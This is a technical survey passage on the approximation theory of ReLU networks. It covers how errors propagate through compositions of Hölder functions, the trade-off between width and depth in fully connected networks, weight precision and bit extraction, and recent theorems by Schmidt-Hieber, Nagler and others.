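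Others have tried to improve the constants for general Hölder functions. Jiao, Shen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Deep Nonparametric Regression on Approximate Manifolds* that a rate means little in high dimensions unless one knows how its constant depends on the dimension. For β > 1, they prove an error bound whose constant grows polynomially with the dimension, whereas the constant in an earlier bound of the same type grows exponentially. Nagler's constants also grow polynomially with the dimension.

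However, these constants appear in the error bound for a network of given size. Solving for the size needed to reach a given error raises them to the power t/β. For example, if the error constant equals t and β = 2, the size gains a factor of t^(t/2), which is 4,096 for t = 8. The network size can therefore grow faster than exponentially in t even when the constant in the error bound is polynomial in t.

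### What sparse means

The constructed network is very sparse. A fully connected network of depth 76 and width 43,200 has about 1.4 × 10^11 parameters. The construction with M = 1,800 uses about 15 million of them, or one in 9,300. Most of the others are zero because the network contains thousands of small product networks side by side, with no connections between them.

Nearly all the nonzero weights are also the same for every target f. Only the 5,292 Taylor coefficients change, because the hats, the products and the final rescaling depend on t, β, K, m and M but not on f. The network is essentially a table of coefficients attached to fixed arithmetic, and it approximates a single Hölder function much as a classical piecewise polynomial does. Any advantage over classical methods must come from something else, such as the composition of several functions.

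The construction needs only one pattern of connections, but Schmidt-Hieber's class contains every network of the given depth and width with at most S nonzero parameters, wherever they are. This flexibility is useful in regression, where the learner doesn't know in advance which variables belong together or how smooth each component is. In the *Rejoinder*, he notes that one could fix the constructed pattern and learn only the nonzero weights, but that the networks might then lose much of their ability to adapt to the structure of the data.

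Leaving the positions of the nonzero parameters free adds little to the metric entropy. Specifying one position among 1.4 × 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so this adds only a logarithmic factor for each nonzero parameter. Once every layer has S units, extra width doesn't increase the metric entropy, because at most S units in a layer can have a nonzero outgoing weight, and the rest can be deleted without changing the function.

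Networks used in practice are rarely this sparse. Ghorbani and colleagues examined VGG-19, an image-recognition network with about 143 million parameters, 123 million of them in fully connected layers. It has far more parameters than training images, of which there were about 1.2 million. They found that the trained weights in the first fully connected layer followed a nearly Gaussian distribution, with first and 99th percentiles of −0.0052 and 0.0057, and they found no sparsity in the weights.

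Some weights may be unnecessary even if their distribution is bell-shaped. Schmidt-Hieber replies that pruning methods, which delete weights after training, can remove about 90% of the parameters in fully connected layers without loss of performance. Other methods train sparse networks from the start. This makes it more plausible that a network needs only a sparse set of weights, although keeping one weight in ten is far less sparse than keeping one in 9,300. Ordinary training still does not search over all sparse patterns. Convolutional networks have many zeros when written as full weight matrices, but their designers fix the positions of those zeros before training.

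Sparsity may not be needed. Kohler and Langer's *Discussion of "Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function"* presents a result for fully connected networks of constant width whose depth grows as a power of the sample size. For compositions of functions with smoothness at least 1, these networks achieve the same convergence rate up to logarithmic factors. The architecture is fully specified, which makes the estimator much easier to implement. Schmidt-Hieber objects that such extremely deep, narrow networks are also quite unlike those used in practice.

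## How errors pass through a composition

To approximate a compositional function f = g_q ∘ … ∘ g_0, we build a ReLU network for each component function and connect the networks in the same order as the functions. The result is also a ReLU network. Each component depends on only a few variables, so its network can be small. But every network after the first receives slightly wrong inputs, and the later functions may magnify these errors. The more they magnify them, the more accurate the earlier networks have to be, which makes those networks larger.

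### The error recursion

Let g̃_i be the network that replaces g_i, and let ε_i be its uniform error, the largest difference between corresponding outputs of the two over the domain of g_i. Let G_i(x) be the true list of intermediate values after step i, and G̃_i(x) the list the networks produce. The accumulated error δ_i is the largest difference between corresponding entries of these two lists over all inputs x. After the first step, δ_0 = ε_0.

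For each later step, consider the value that the true function g_i would give on the networks' slightly wrong input. The triangle inequality uses this value to split the error into two parts:

|G_i(x) − G̃_i(x)| ≤ |g_i(G_(i−1)(x)) − g_i(G̃_(i−1)(x))| + |g_i(G̃_(i−1)(x)) − g̃_i(G̃_(i−1)(x))|.

The first part compares one function at two inputs, which are at most δ_(i−1) apart. If β_i is at most 1, the Hölder condition limits this part to Q δ_(i−1)^(β_i), where Q is the Hölder constant of g_i. If β_i is larger than 1, the first derivatives of g_i are bounded, so the limit is Q δ_(i−1), where Q is now a Lipschitz constant. The second part compares two functions at the same input, so it is at most ε_i. With p_i = min(β_i, 1), the two cases combine into

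δ_i ≤ Q δ_(i−1)^(p_i) + ε_i.

Smoothness beyond 1 does not improve the exponent further. The identity function, for example, has derivatives of every order but passes an error on unchanged.

For two functions, the recursion gives

δ_1 ≤ Q ε_0^(p_1) + ε_1.

For three functions, we also need the inequality (a + b)^p ≤ a^p + b^p, which holds for nonnegative a and b when p is between 0 and 1. It gives

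δ_2 ≤ Q (Q ε_0^(p_1) + ε_1)^(p_2) + ε_2 ≤ Q^(1+p_2) ε_0^(p_1 p_2) + Q ε_1^(p_2) + ε_2.

In longer compositions too, each component's own error appears once, raised to the product of the exponents p of all later functions and multiplied by a constant. Schmidt-Hieber proves this in Lemma 3 of his paper.

The derivation assumes that each network's output stays in the domain of the next function. But a network may return −0.002 where the true value is 0, and if the next function g_i is a square root, g_i(G̃_(i−1)(x)) is then undefined. Even when g_i extends beyond its domain, the error bound for g̃_i does not cover inputs outside it. Schmidt-Hieber therefore rescales all intermediate values to [0,1] and clips each network's output to that interval. Two extra layers compute 1 − σ(1 − x), which replaces values above 1 with 1, and the next ReLU replaces negative values with 0. This adds four nonzero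 parameters per component. Nagler clips a number t to any interval [a, b] with one hidden layer of two units, which computes a + σ(t − a) − σ(t − b). As in the multiplication tree, clipping never increases the error.

The recursion also depends on uniform error. Mhaskar and Poggio (2019) point out in *Function approximation by deep networks* that an outer function and the network replacing it receive differently distributed inputs, so there is no natural distribution for averaging the error. Suppose the network for an outer function is wrong by 1 on an interval of length 0.0001 and exact everywhere else in [0,1]. Its mean squared error for uniformly distributed inputs is 0.0001. But if the inner function always takes values in that interval, the composition is wrong by 1 everywhere. The fixed-depth networks that approximate a Hölder function well on average over the cube therefore can't simply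 be used as parts of a composition.

The norms in Lemma 3 ignore sets of measure zero. Ignoring even a single point can be a problem, because an inner function could be constant and map every input to that point. Schmidt-Hieber and Vu therefore replace these norms with true suprema.

### When every component is Lipschitz

Suppose every β_i is at least 1, so that every p_i equals 1, and let C be a Lipschitz constant that works for all the components. If every component network has the same error η, the recursion becomes δ_i ≤ C δ_(i−1) + η, and the final error is at most

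(1 + C + C² + … + C^q) η.

Each additional function multiplies the existing error by at most C and adds at most η. The average of two numbers has C = 1 if we measure a change in the inputs by its largest coordinate, so the errors add up without being multiplied. The sum of two numbers has C = 2, as does the product of two numbers in [0,1]. If C is below 1, the total error stays below η/(1 − C) however many functions are composed.

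The eight-variable tree has three levels. With C = 2, the accumulated error is at most η after the first level, 3η after the second and 7η after the third. The binary tree that multiplies eight numbers has the same factor, 7. If all seven functions are sums and each network's output is too large by η, the final error is exactly 4η + 2η + η = 7η, so the bound cannot be improved without further assumptions.

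For a total error of 0.01, each component network therefore needs an accuracy of 0.01/7, or about 0.0014. If the components have smoothness β = 2, each network needs on the order of (0.01/7)^(-2/2) = 700 parameters, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, and the seven together need about 4,900. For a generic function of eight variables with the same smoothness, the corresponding count is 0.01^(-8/2), or 100 million.

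Giving every component the same accuracy is the best choice here. An error in the first level counts four times as much as one in the last, which favors making the first-level networks more accurate. But there are also four times as many of them, so improving their accuracy takes a larger increase in total network size, and the two effects cancel.

The composition still needs far fewer coefficients when the constants are included. Suppose each component has Hölder radius K = 4, which allows values up to 1, partial derivatives adding up to 2 and Hölder constants for the derivatives adding up to 1. A Taylor error of 0.01/7 then requires a grid of 54² points with three coefficients at each, or 61,236 coefficients for all seven functions. A generic eight-variable function with the same radius requires 21^8 grid points with nine coefficients at each, or about 340 billion coefficients. This comparison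 favours the generic function, because the tree function can have a larger radius than its components.

A balanced tree with d inputs, where d is a power of 2, has log₂ d levels and d − 1 functions of two variables. The largest term in the error factor is about C^(log₂ d), which equals d^(log₂ C). For C = 2 the whole factor is d − 1, and for C = 4 it is (d² − 1)/3. The factor grows polynomially in d because the number of levels grows only logarithmically.

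How much the errors grow depends on the shape of the composition. In a chain, the first function combines x_1 and x_2, the second combines the result with x_3, and so on. The chain again has d − 1 functions of two variables, but each is now on its own level, so for C = 2 the error factor is 2^(d−1) − 1. The next table gives the parameter counts for β = 2, C = 2 and ε = 0.01, with the same error for every component and with constants and logarithms left out as before.

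| Inputs d | Balanced tree | Chain | Generic function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4,900 | 88,900 | 10^8 |
| 64 | 396,900 | 5.8 × 10^22 | 10^64 |
| 1,024 | 1.0 × 10^8 | 9.2 × 10^312 | 10^1,024 |

For a fixed d, the tree and the chain have the same exponent in ε, so they look the same in a theorem that hides its constants. Those constants differ enormously when there are many inputs, but the difference shrinks if the functions are less steep. With C = 1, the error factor is log₂ d for the tree and d − 1 for the chain.

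Nagler and Langer prove the Lipschitz version of the recursion in their error propagation lemma (Lemma 4.3). For ℓ successive functions with Lipschitz constant C, the total error is at most ℓ · max(C^(ℓ−1), 1) times the largest component error. Their Theorem 4.4 turns this into a statement about network size. Let s* and d* be the smoothness and dimension of the component with the largest ratio of dimension to smoothness. The theorem gives every component an accuracy of

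ε / (ℓ(C + 1)^ℓ),

which calls for fully connected component networks of width N and depth about L, with N²L² of the order of this accuracy raised to the power −d*/s*. Running the components of one level in parallel multiplies the width by at most the largest number of values at any level, and stacking the levels multiplies the depth by ℓ.

For C = 2 and ℓ = 10, the factor ℓ(C + 1)^ℓ is 590,490. N²L² must then be 590,490 times as large as for a single component with accuracy ε if d*/s* = 1, and about 3.5 × 10^11 times as large if d*/s* = 2. Neither increase changes the exponent of ε, but for realistic accuracies the factor can matter more than the exponent.

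Much of this factor comes from how the proof is organised. Nagler and Langer approximate each function on a slightly enlarged set instead of clipping. The set is wide enough to contain the inaccurate values from the previous level. If it reaches beyond the function's domain, one must first extend the function or clip after all. To keep the enlargements wide enough, they let the permitted error grow by a factor of C + 1 from level to level. Their induction already shows that the final error is at most (C + 1)^(ℓ+1) times the starting accuracy, a factor of 177,147 in the example. With clipping and equal component errors, the recursion gives a factor of 1 + 2 + … + 2^9 = 1,023.

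Schmidt-Hieber's constant is also crude. It multiplies powers of the Hölder radii instead of Lipschitz constants, because he rescales every intermediate interval to [0,1]. For the eight-variable tree with K = 4, his lemma bounds the total error by 20,480η instead of 7η.

### Rough components and effective smoothness

Small errors can grow much more when a later function has smoothness below 1. The square root, for example, has β = 1/2. If the true value is 0 and the network returns δ > 0, taking the square root turns the error δ into √δ, so an error of 0.0001 becomes 0.01, and an error of 0.01 becomes 0.1.

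Let g(x_1, x_2) have smoothness 2 and values in [0,1]. To approximate f = √g to within ε = 0.01, we need a network for g that is accurate to about ε² = 0.0001. Because g has two variables and smoothness 2, this network needs on the order of 0.0001^(-2/2) = 10,000 parameters. Approximating g itself to within 0.01 would take only on the order of 100.

The problem arises only where g comes close to 0. If g never falls below 1/4, the square root is Lipschitz with constant 1 on the values g takes, and 100 parameters are enough for g. The difficulty of approximating a composition therefore depends partly on the domain of each component.

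The network for the square root adds to the total number of parameters. The general theorem for functions of one variable with smoothness 1/2 gives ε^(-1/(1/2)), again 10,000 parameters, but it covers every such function. The square root is smooth away from 0, and seven straight pieces, short near 0 and longer further away, approximate it to within 0.01 on [0,1]. A single hidden layer of seven units is therefore enough for this function, but the inner network cannot be reduced in the same way.

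The bump argument for Hölder balls shows why. Let g consist of small bumps on a flat background at 0. With smoothness 2, a bump of width h can have a height of order h², which the square root raises to order h. Bumps with a width of order ε can therefore change f by more than 2ε. For ε = 0.01, on the order of 10,000 of them fit in the square, so specifying f to within ε takes at least about that many bits. The class of Lipschitz functions of two variables has entropy of the same order, so the square root reduces g's effective smoothness from 2 to 1.

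The same calculation works for any composition. Let P_i be the product of min(β_l, 1) over all functions l that come after g_i, with P_q = 1. An error ε_i in component i contributes about ε_i^(P_i) to the final error. To keep this contribution at ε, we need ε_i = ε^(1/P_i), and a network with this accuracy has on the order of

ε_i^(-t_i/β_i) = ε^(-t_i/(β_i P_i))

parameters. The effective smoothness is therefore

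β_i* = β_i · P_i = β_i · min(β_(i+1), 1) · … · min(β_q, 1),

and the whole network has a number of nonzero parameters of order

ε^(-t_0/β_0*) + ε^(-t_1/β_1*) + … + ε^(-t_q/β_q*),

up to a factor log(1/ε) and constants, which include the number of components at each level. The total number of inputs d does not appear in any exponent. The component networks at one level run in parallel and the levels follow one another, so the depths add up. With Schmidt-Hieber's component networks, the total depth remains of order log(1/ε), and clipping and joining the levels adds only 3q layers. Nagler expects that composing his newer networks will remove the unnecessary logarithmic factors, but he has not proved it.

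As ε shrinks, the level with the largest ratio t_i/β_i* dominates the sum. *Beyond Consistency* (2026), a paper on survival analysis, calls it the bottleneck level. In one of its examples, a tree with ten inputs, the first level has two functions of two variables and two of three, and all later functions have two variables. If every function has smoothness 2, the functions of three variables are the bottleneck, with exponent 3/2. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, approximating each function of three variables takes about 1,000 parameters, and each function of two variables takes about 100. A generic function of ten variables with the same smoothness takes 10^10.

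A rough function's position in the composition matters as well as its roughness. The next table lists the exponents for the eight-variable tree, where every t_i is 2, from the first level to the last.

| Smoothness β_0, β_1, β_2 | Effective smoothness | Exponents t_i/β_i* |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1/2, 2, 2 | 1/2, 2, 2 | 4, 1, 1 |
| 2, 2, 1/2 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 2, 2, 4 |
| 2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 | 4, 8, 4 |

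A rough first level needs a large network itself but doesn't increase the size the other levels need, because it acts before they introduce any error. A rough last level increases the network size that every earlier level needs. In the last row, the losses from the two rough levels multiply, and the largest exponent is 8. The recursion guarantees only a smoothness of 1/4 for the whole function, so the fair comparison is with a generic eight-variable function of that smoothness, which has exponent 32. A generic eight-variable function with smoothness 2 has exponent 4, but a composition with two rough levels is generally not that smooth.

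Exponents also multiply in compositions of functions from anisotropic Besov spaces, where smoothness may differ from one direction to another. *Approximation and learning of anisotropic and mixed smooth functions* (2026) treats all the functions after a given function as a single map in its proof. Each of these later functions is Hölder continuous, so the combined map is Hölder continuous with an exponent equal to the product of theirs. The error in approximating the given function passes through this map once.

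### Why the proof needed a correction

Schmidt-Hieber overlooked one consequence of these exponents in his original proof, which he and Vu corrected in 2023. In the bound for a single component, the grid size M gives a Taylor error of order M^(-β/t), and the precision m gives a multiplication error of order M 2^(-m). He originally chose a common M large enough for the bottleneck level and set the common m to log₂ n, where n is the number of data points in his regression problem.

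With these choices, the multiplication error of each component is of order ε², where ε is the target error for the whole composition. The later functions turn this error into (ε²)^(P_i) = ε^(2P_i), which is larger than ε whenever P_i is below 1/2. One later square root gives P_i = 1/2 and causes no difficulty, but two give P_i = 1/4. For ε = 0.01, the multiplication error of 0.0001 can then grow to 0.1, ten times the permitted total.

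Schmidt-Hieber and Vu's separate choices for each level avoid this. They make M_i just large enough that the Taylor error is acceptable after passing through the later functions. Keeping the multiplication error below the Taylor error then leads to

m_i = (β_i + t_i)/(2β_i* + t_i) · log₂ n,

rounded up. The fraction exceeds 1 exactly when P_i is below 1/2, the case in which the original precision was too low. With two later square roots and β_i = t_i = 2, it is 4/3.

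When the later functions are smooth, the fraction is below 1 and the correction reduces the number of layers required. In the eight-variable tree with smoothness 2 throughout, the fraction is 2/3 at every level, which lowers the theorem's minimum depth by a third. The correction does not change the theorem's convergence rate.

*Generalized Deep Regression for Repeated Measurements* fixes the problem without separate choices for each level. It uses one grid size and one precision for all levels, but sets m to a sufficiently large multiple of the logarithm of the sample size. The obstacle was therefore the original m, which was too small for some compositions, rather than the common grid. The larger m increases the depth by only a constant factor.

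### Graphs instead of levels

Mhaskar and Poggio represent the target function as a directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each node computes a function of the values on its incoming arrows and can pass the result to several other nodes. Their example has nine inputs and ten functions, one of which passes its result to three others.

Their theorem on "good propagation of errors" replaces the function at every node by an approximation. The error at a node is then at most the node's own approximation error plus a Lipschitz constant times the distance between the true and approximate inputs. This is the recursion with p_i = 1. Like Nagler and Langer's lemma, the theorem does not apply to functions such as the square root near 0, which Schmidt-Hieber's lemma covers.

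Any such graph can also be arranged in levels. If a value skips a level, an identity function carries it forward without adding any error. The graph is still more compact than a tree when several functions use the same result, because one network computes that result for all of them, whereas a tree would contain a separate copy for each.

The theorem does not depend on the method of approximation. Mhaskar and Poggio apply it to spherical polynomials, to shallow ReLU networks and to a related kind of shallow network, each time extending a known result for one function to the whole graph. With N units, their shallow ReLU networks approximate a suitable function of q variables with an error of order N^(-2/q). For a binary tree with 1,024 inputs, a single shallow network has an error of order N^(-1/512), while a deep network with N units at each node has an error of order N^(-1). Halving the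 error bound therefore takes twice as many units in the deep network and 2^512, or about 10^154, times as many in the shallow one.

Both rates are upper bounds, so comparing them doesn't by itself prove that a shallow network needs so many units. The deep network's constant also depends on the graph. If the functions at the nodes have Lipschitz constant 2, that constant includes the factor of 1,023 by which errors grow in a balanced tree of this size.

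### When intermediate values fill only part of the cube

A component can be easier to approximate than we would expect from its number of variables. A function deep in the composition takes the outputs of earlier functions as its inputs, and these may be so closely related that they fill only a thin part of the cube. The network approximating that function then needs to be accurate only on that part.

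In their compositional theorem, Nagler and Langer assign each component the Minkowski dimension of the set of inputs it actually receives. This dimension may be smaller than the component's number of variables. If the number of cubes of side r needed to cover the set grows like r^(-d) as r shrinks, the dimension is d. A smooth curve has dimension 1 and a smooth surface has dimension 2, and the definition also applies to irregular sets such as fractals.

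Because of approximation errors, the earlier networks return values near the low-dimensional set but usually not on it. All points within a small distance of a curve in a square form a band, which is two-dimensional however narrow it is. If every component had to work on such a band, the low dimension of the original set would seem to be lost.

Nagler and Langer avoid this because their result for a single function requires a bound on the number of cubes at only one scale, r = ε^(1/s), where s is the smoothness. They assume that s is at least 1, so this scale is no finer than ε, and the band needs about as many cubes as the curve. For example, if a straight line of length 1 is thickened by 0.001 on each side, about ten squares of side 0.1 cover either the line or the resulting band. The band needs many more squares than the line only when the squares are much smaller. At side 0.0001, the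 line needs 10,000 and the band needs 200,000.

In one example, a final function h combines m features, each computed from a few coordinates of the input. If the features are Lipschitz, the set of feature values has a Minkowski dimension no larger than that of the set of inputs, because a Lipschitz map can't increase this dimension. Suppose there are 50 features, h has smoothness 2 and the inputs lie on a three-dimensional set. The exponent of 1/ε for h is then 3/2 instead of 25. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, this reduces the size measure N²L² from 10^50 to 1,000.

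Nagler and Langer motivate the assumption with a 2019 finding by Ansuini and colleagues that the hidden layers of trained networks produce values concentrated on low-dimensional sets. This support is indirect because the finding is about values inside trained networks, while the theorem's assumption is about the intermediate values of the target function.

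## Trading width against depth in fully connected networks

Schmidt-Hieber's networks for the component functions are wide, shallow and very sparse. Fully connected networks can approximate Hölder functions just as well, and they are easier to set up because one only has to choose their width and depth. For the same accuracy, a deep and narrow fully connected network needs far fewer parameters than a wide and shallow one, but each parameter must be specified to many more digits.

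Here the target is a function of d variables with smoothness β in a Hölder ball of fixed radius. If the target is one component of a composition, d stands for the component dimension t.

### Wide networks

A sparse network with units for each grid cell has width of order ε^(-d/β), and making it fully connected would roughly square the number of parameters. Kohler and Langer (2020), in *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression*, avoid this by storing the Taylor coefficients in the connections between two wide layers.

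The construction divides the cube into M^d large cells and each large cell into M^d small ones. In simplified form, one layer has a unit for each large cell, which is active only when x lies in that cell. The next layer has a unit for each position within a large cell. The weight from a large cell's unit to a position's unit is the Taylor coefficient for the small cell at that position in that large cell. Since only one large cell's unit is active, the second layer receives only the coefficients for the small cells inside it. Further units then select the coefficient for the small cell that contains x.

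With two variables and M = 10, the two layers have 100 units each and 10,000 connections between them, enough for 10,000 small cells of side 0.01. In general, layers with of order M^d units handle M^(2d) cells of side M^(-2), and the error is of order M^(-2β). If N = M^d, the fully connected network has width of order N, depth of order log N and error of order N^(-2β/d).

This takes on the order of ε^(-d/β) log(1/ε) parameters, as many as Schmidt-Hieber's sparse network.

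### Why depth counts twice

Deep networks can use far fewer parameters. For example, storing the value of a one-variable Lipschitz function at each of 10,000 grid points takes 10,000 weights. A deep network can instead divide the grid into 100 patches of 100 points and store two numbers for each patch: the function's value at the start of the patch, and a code whose digits record how the function rises and falls from one grid point to the next.

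Given an input x, the network looks up the code for the patch that contains x and passes that code to a decoder, a stack of about 100 layers that extracts the digits one at a time. All patches share the same decoder. The lookup for 100 codes and the decoder each need on the order of 100 weights. Doubling both the patches and the decoder layers doubles the number of weights but quadruples the number of grid points.

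Yarotsky (2018), in *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks*, proved that a construction of this kind works in any dimension. His networks of constant width 2d + 10 approximate Lipschitz functions with an error of order S^(-2/d), where S is the number of parameters, while networks of fixed depth that interpolate between stored values have an error of order S^(-1/d). Kohler and Langer and, independently, Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk (2020) extended the faster rate to every smoothness β. Up to logarithmic factors, the error is of order S^(-β/d) at fixed depth and S^(-2β/d) at fixed width.

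Later work covers networks of intermediate width and depth. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a network of width N and depth L has an error of (N²L²)^(-β/d). Doubling the width therefore reduces the error by the same factor as doubling the depth, but it quadruples the number of parameters, N²L, while doubling the depth only doubles it.

For example, if d = 8, β = 2 and ε = 0.01, then N²L² must be 0.01^(-8/2) = 10^8, so the product of width and depth must be 10,000. In the following table, a width or depth of 1 stands for a constant.

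| Width N | Depth L | Parameters N²L | Bits per parameter | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10^8 | 1 | 10^8 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10^7 | 10 | 10^8 |
| 100 | 100 | 10^6 | 100 | 10^8 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10^5 | 1,000 | 10^8 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10^4 | 10,000 | 10^8 |

The constants can be enormous. For d = 8 and β = 2, Kohler and Langer's theorem for constant-width networks requires at least 5.8 × 10^10 units per layer, though they did not try to minimise the constants. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk's networks have a width of only 26.

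### Precision as a hidden cost

The metric entropy of the Hölder ball explains the last two columns of the table. Describing an arbitrary target in this example takes about 10^8 bits, whatever the shape of the network. The wide network has 10^8 weights, so about one bit per weight is enough. The deep network has only 10^4 weights, so each must hold about 10,000 bits on average, or 3,000 decimal digits.

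Common software stores each weight in 32 bits or fewer. At 32 bits, any network for this task needs at least about three million weights, again ignoring constants. Fully connected networks are easy to implement, and Kohler and Langer print a few lines of Python that train one with standard packages, but the default 32-bit weights in these packages cannot hold the numbers that the deep construction needs.

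Ou, Schenkel and Bölcskei (2024), in *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks*, work out how precision affects the error for Lipschitz functions of one variable. They allow each weight b bits after the binary point and look at the best possible worst-case error. Over a wide range of b, this error is of order

1/(N²Lb).

A network with about N²L weights of b bits each has about N²Lb bits in total, so in this range the error depends only on the total number of bits.

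The range ends when b reaches the order of L log N, after which more bits help by at most a constant factor. This many bits are enough because each layer can magnify the error from rounding the weights by a factor of about N, so L layers can magnify it by about N^L, and L log N bits keep the magnified error small. The number of bits per weight that a network can use therefore grows with its depth, and is only about log N when the depth is fixed.

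Very low precision causes a different problem in shallow networks. If every weight is a multiple of 2^(-b), a network with L affine maps outputs a multiple of 2^(-Lb) at x = 1. With b = 1 and L = 5, that output is a multiple of 1/32, so the network approximates the constant function 1/64 with an error of at least 1/64. More width does not help, because sums of multiples of 1/32 are still multiples of 1/32.

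Ou and colleagues also show how to trade precision for depth by converting any ReLU network into one that computes exactly the same function with k times fewer bits per weight. The new network is at most 16 times as wide and k + 2 times as deep. Reducing the weights of the deep network in the example from 10,000 bits to 32 would mean k = 313, and its 10,000 layers would become about three million. Their bound on the total number of bits grows by at most a constant factor, so the conversion stores the same information in more layers with fewer bits per weight.

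The weights of the deep networks can also change abruptly with the target f. In Yarotsky's fixed-depth networks, the weights that depend on f are its values at grid points, so a small change in f changes them only slightly. But in the deep networks, a small change in f can move a rounded value to the next level. If that value is near the start of a patch, one of the leading digits of the code changes, and the code jumps.

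Yarotsky proved that, for continuous target functions, achieving any power of S better than S^(-1/d) requires growing depth and weights that depend discontinuously on the target. *Riemannian Neural Optimal Transport* (2026) summarises Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk's corresponding result for every smoothness β, which shows that β/d is the best possible exponent with continuously varying weights and that larger exponents, up to 2β/d, require discontinuous weights.

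### Bit extraction

The decoder must read the digits of a number using only weighted sums and ReLUs. In 1998, Bartlett and colleagues introduced a method for this, called bit extraction, to prove a lower bound on the capacity of networks. Yarotsky and later authors adapted it to approximation.

In binary, a code with digits b_1, b_2, … is

θ = b_1/2 + b_2/4 + b_3/8 + …

The first digit, b_1, is 1 if θ is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Doubling θ and subtracting b_1 leaves the remainder 2θ − b_1, whose digits are b_2, b_3 and so on. Repeating this step gives the remaining digits. For θ = 0.6875, which is 0.1011 in binary, the digits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the remainders are 0.375, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.

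A ReLU network's output is continuous, so it cannot jump from 0 to 1 at θ = 1/2. It has to rise along a ramp that fits between 1/2 and the largest code below it. With m binary digits, these two codes are 2^(-m) apart, so the slope must be at least 2^m, which is about 10^3,010 for 10,000 digits. The networks of Shen, Yang and Zhang (2022) use binary codes, and their weights grow exponentially with the depth. Yarotsky's networks use all three digits of base 3, which requires similarly steep ramps.

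Ou and colleagues avoid the steep ramps by writing the same digits in base 3,

θ = b_1/3 + b_2/9 + b_3/27 + …,

where each digit is still 0 or 1. Because the digit 2 never occurs, there is a gap between the possible codes. If b_1 = 0, the largest possible code is 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/6. If b_1 = 1, the code is at least 1/3. The ramp can rise anywhere between 1/6 and 1/3, so

b_1 = σ(6θ − 1) − σ(6θ − 2)

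holds exactly for every possible code. Its slope is 6, however many digits the code has. The remainder is now 3θ − b_1.

The digits 1, 0, 1 and 1 give the code 31/81, or about 0.383. The two ReLU units return 1.296 and 0.296, which differ by 1, the first digit. The remainder is 4/27, or about 0.148. In the next step both units return 0, so the second digit is 0.

This keeps the decoder's weights small, but the code must still be just as precise. Each step multiplies the remainder by 3, along with any error in it, so an error much larger than 3^(-m) in the code can corrupt one of its m digits. The theorems below bound the magnitude of the weights but not the number of digits needed to write them.

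A wide layer can read several digits at once. The first n digits have 2^n possible combinations, and the codes for each combination lie in a separate short interval. The gaps between these intervals are at least 3^(−n−1) long. Nagler uses one hidden layer to compute all n digits and the remainder as piecewise linear functions of θ. These functions are exact on the intervals and move from one interval's values to the next in the gaps. His construction reads nine digits with 1,024 units and weights of at most 354,294. A layer of width N can therefore read on the order of log N digits, and its weights grow only like a power of N. With L such layers, the decoder reads on the order of L log N digits.

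### Looking up the codes

The network also has to map each input to the code for its patch. It does this by numbering the patches and applying a piecewise linear function whose value at each number is that patch's code. A single hidden layer needs about one unit for each bend of such a function, but two hidden layers of about 3N units can produce N² bends.

A ReLU network can place bends of the right size, upward or downward, at N² points on a line using about 2N units in its second layer. The points are divided into N groups of N. The first layer provides the bends for a set of zigzag functions, one for each position in a group. The function for position j crosses zero at the jth point of every group. A ReLU creates a new bend wherever its input crosses zero, so applying one to this function creates N bends at once.

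Placing L of these blocks one after another gives N²L codes. Since the decoder reads L log N digits from each code, the network can store and retrieve on the order of

N²L · L log N = N²L² log N

digits. One factor L comes from the number of codes and the other from their length.

### From Schmidt-Hieber's bound to Nagler's

Successive papers came closer to making full use of this capacity. Lu and colleagues (2021) varied width and depth together for whole-number β, with extra logarithmic factors in both. Shen, Yang and Zhang removed these factors for β up to 1. Yang's *On the optimal approximation of Sobolev and Besov functions* (2024) then covered every β. None of these results accounts for the size of the weights. In February 2026, Nagler and Langer limited the weights to order N but needed somewhat more depth.

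Nagler's theorem of October 2026 removes the remaining gaps. For every β > 0 and every dimension d, there are constants A and C such that for all N ≥ 2 and L ≥ 1, fully connected networks of width AN and depth AL, with no weight or bias above 1 in absolute value, approximate every function in the Hölder ball of radius 1 with an error of at most

C (N²L² log N)^(-β/d).

The theorem requires no relation between N and L, so it covers shallow networks, networks of constant width and everything in between.

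The following table is based on Nagler's comparison and omits constant factors.

| Result | Smoothness | Width | Depth | Largest weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt-Hieber, sparse | any β | N² | log N | 1 | N^(-2β/d) |
| Yarotsky | β ≤ 1 | 1 | L | not tracked | L^(-2β/d) |
| Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk | any β | 1 | L | not tracked | L^(-2β/d) |
| Kohler and Langer, wide | any β | N | log N | not tracked | N^(-2β/d) |
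| Kohler and Langer, deep | any β | 1 | L | not tracked | L^(-2β/d) |
| Lu and colleagues | whole-number β | N log N | L log L | not tracked | (N²L²)^(-β/d) |
| Shen, Yang and Zhang | β ≤ 1 | N | L | exponential in L | (N²L² log N)^(-β/d) |
| Yang | any β | N | L | at least exponential in L | (N²L²)^(-β/d) |
| Ou and colleagues | β = d = 1 | N | L | 1 | (N²L² log N)^(-1) |
| Nagler and Langer | any β | N | L + L√(log L / log N) | N | (N²L²)^(-β/d) |
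| Nagler | any β | N | L | 1 | (N²L² log N)^(-β/d) |

The last improvements are numerically small. With N = 100 and L = 10,000, Nagler and Langer's additional term makes the network about 2.4 times as deep. For d = 8, β = 2 and N = 1,000, the factor log N in Nagler's bound reduces the error by a factor of about 1.6. These improvements matter theoretically because no network of this size with weights at most polynomial in N can have a smaller error, up to constants (see the next section).

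### One digit per coefficient

To reach this error, Nagler divides the cube into K^d cells of side 1/K, with K^d of order N²L² log N. The network can store only about K^d digits, which leaves a constant number for each Taylor coefficient. But writing a coefficient to accuracy K^(-β) takes on the order of log K digits. Earlier constructions for β > 1 stored the coefficients separately and so lost a logarithmic factor.

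For β up to 1, Shen, Yang and Zhang had already found a solution. They round each value of f down to a multiple of a small step λ of order K^(-β). Neighbouring values of f differ by at most λ, so the rounded values differ by −1, 0 or 1 steps. One digit can encode each difference, and adding up the differences recovers the rounded values.

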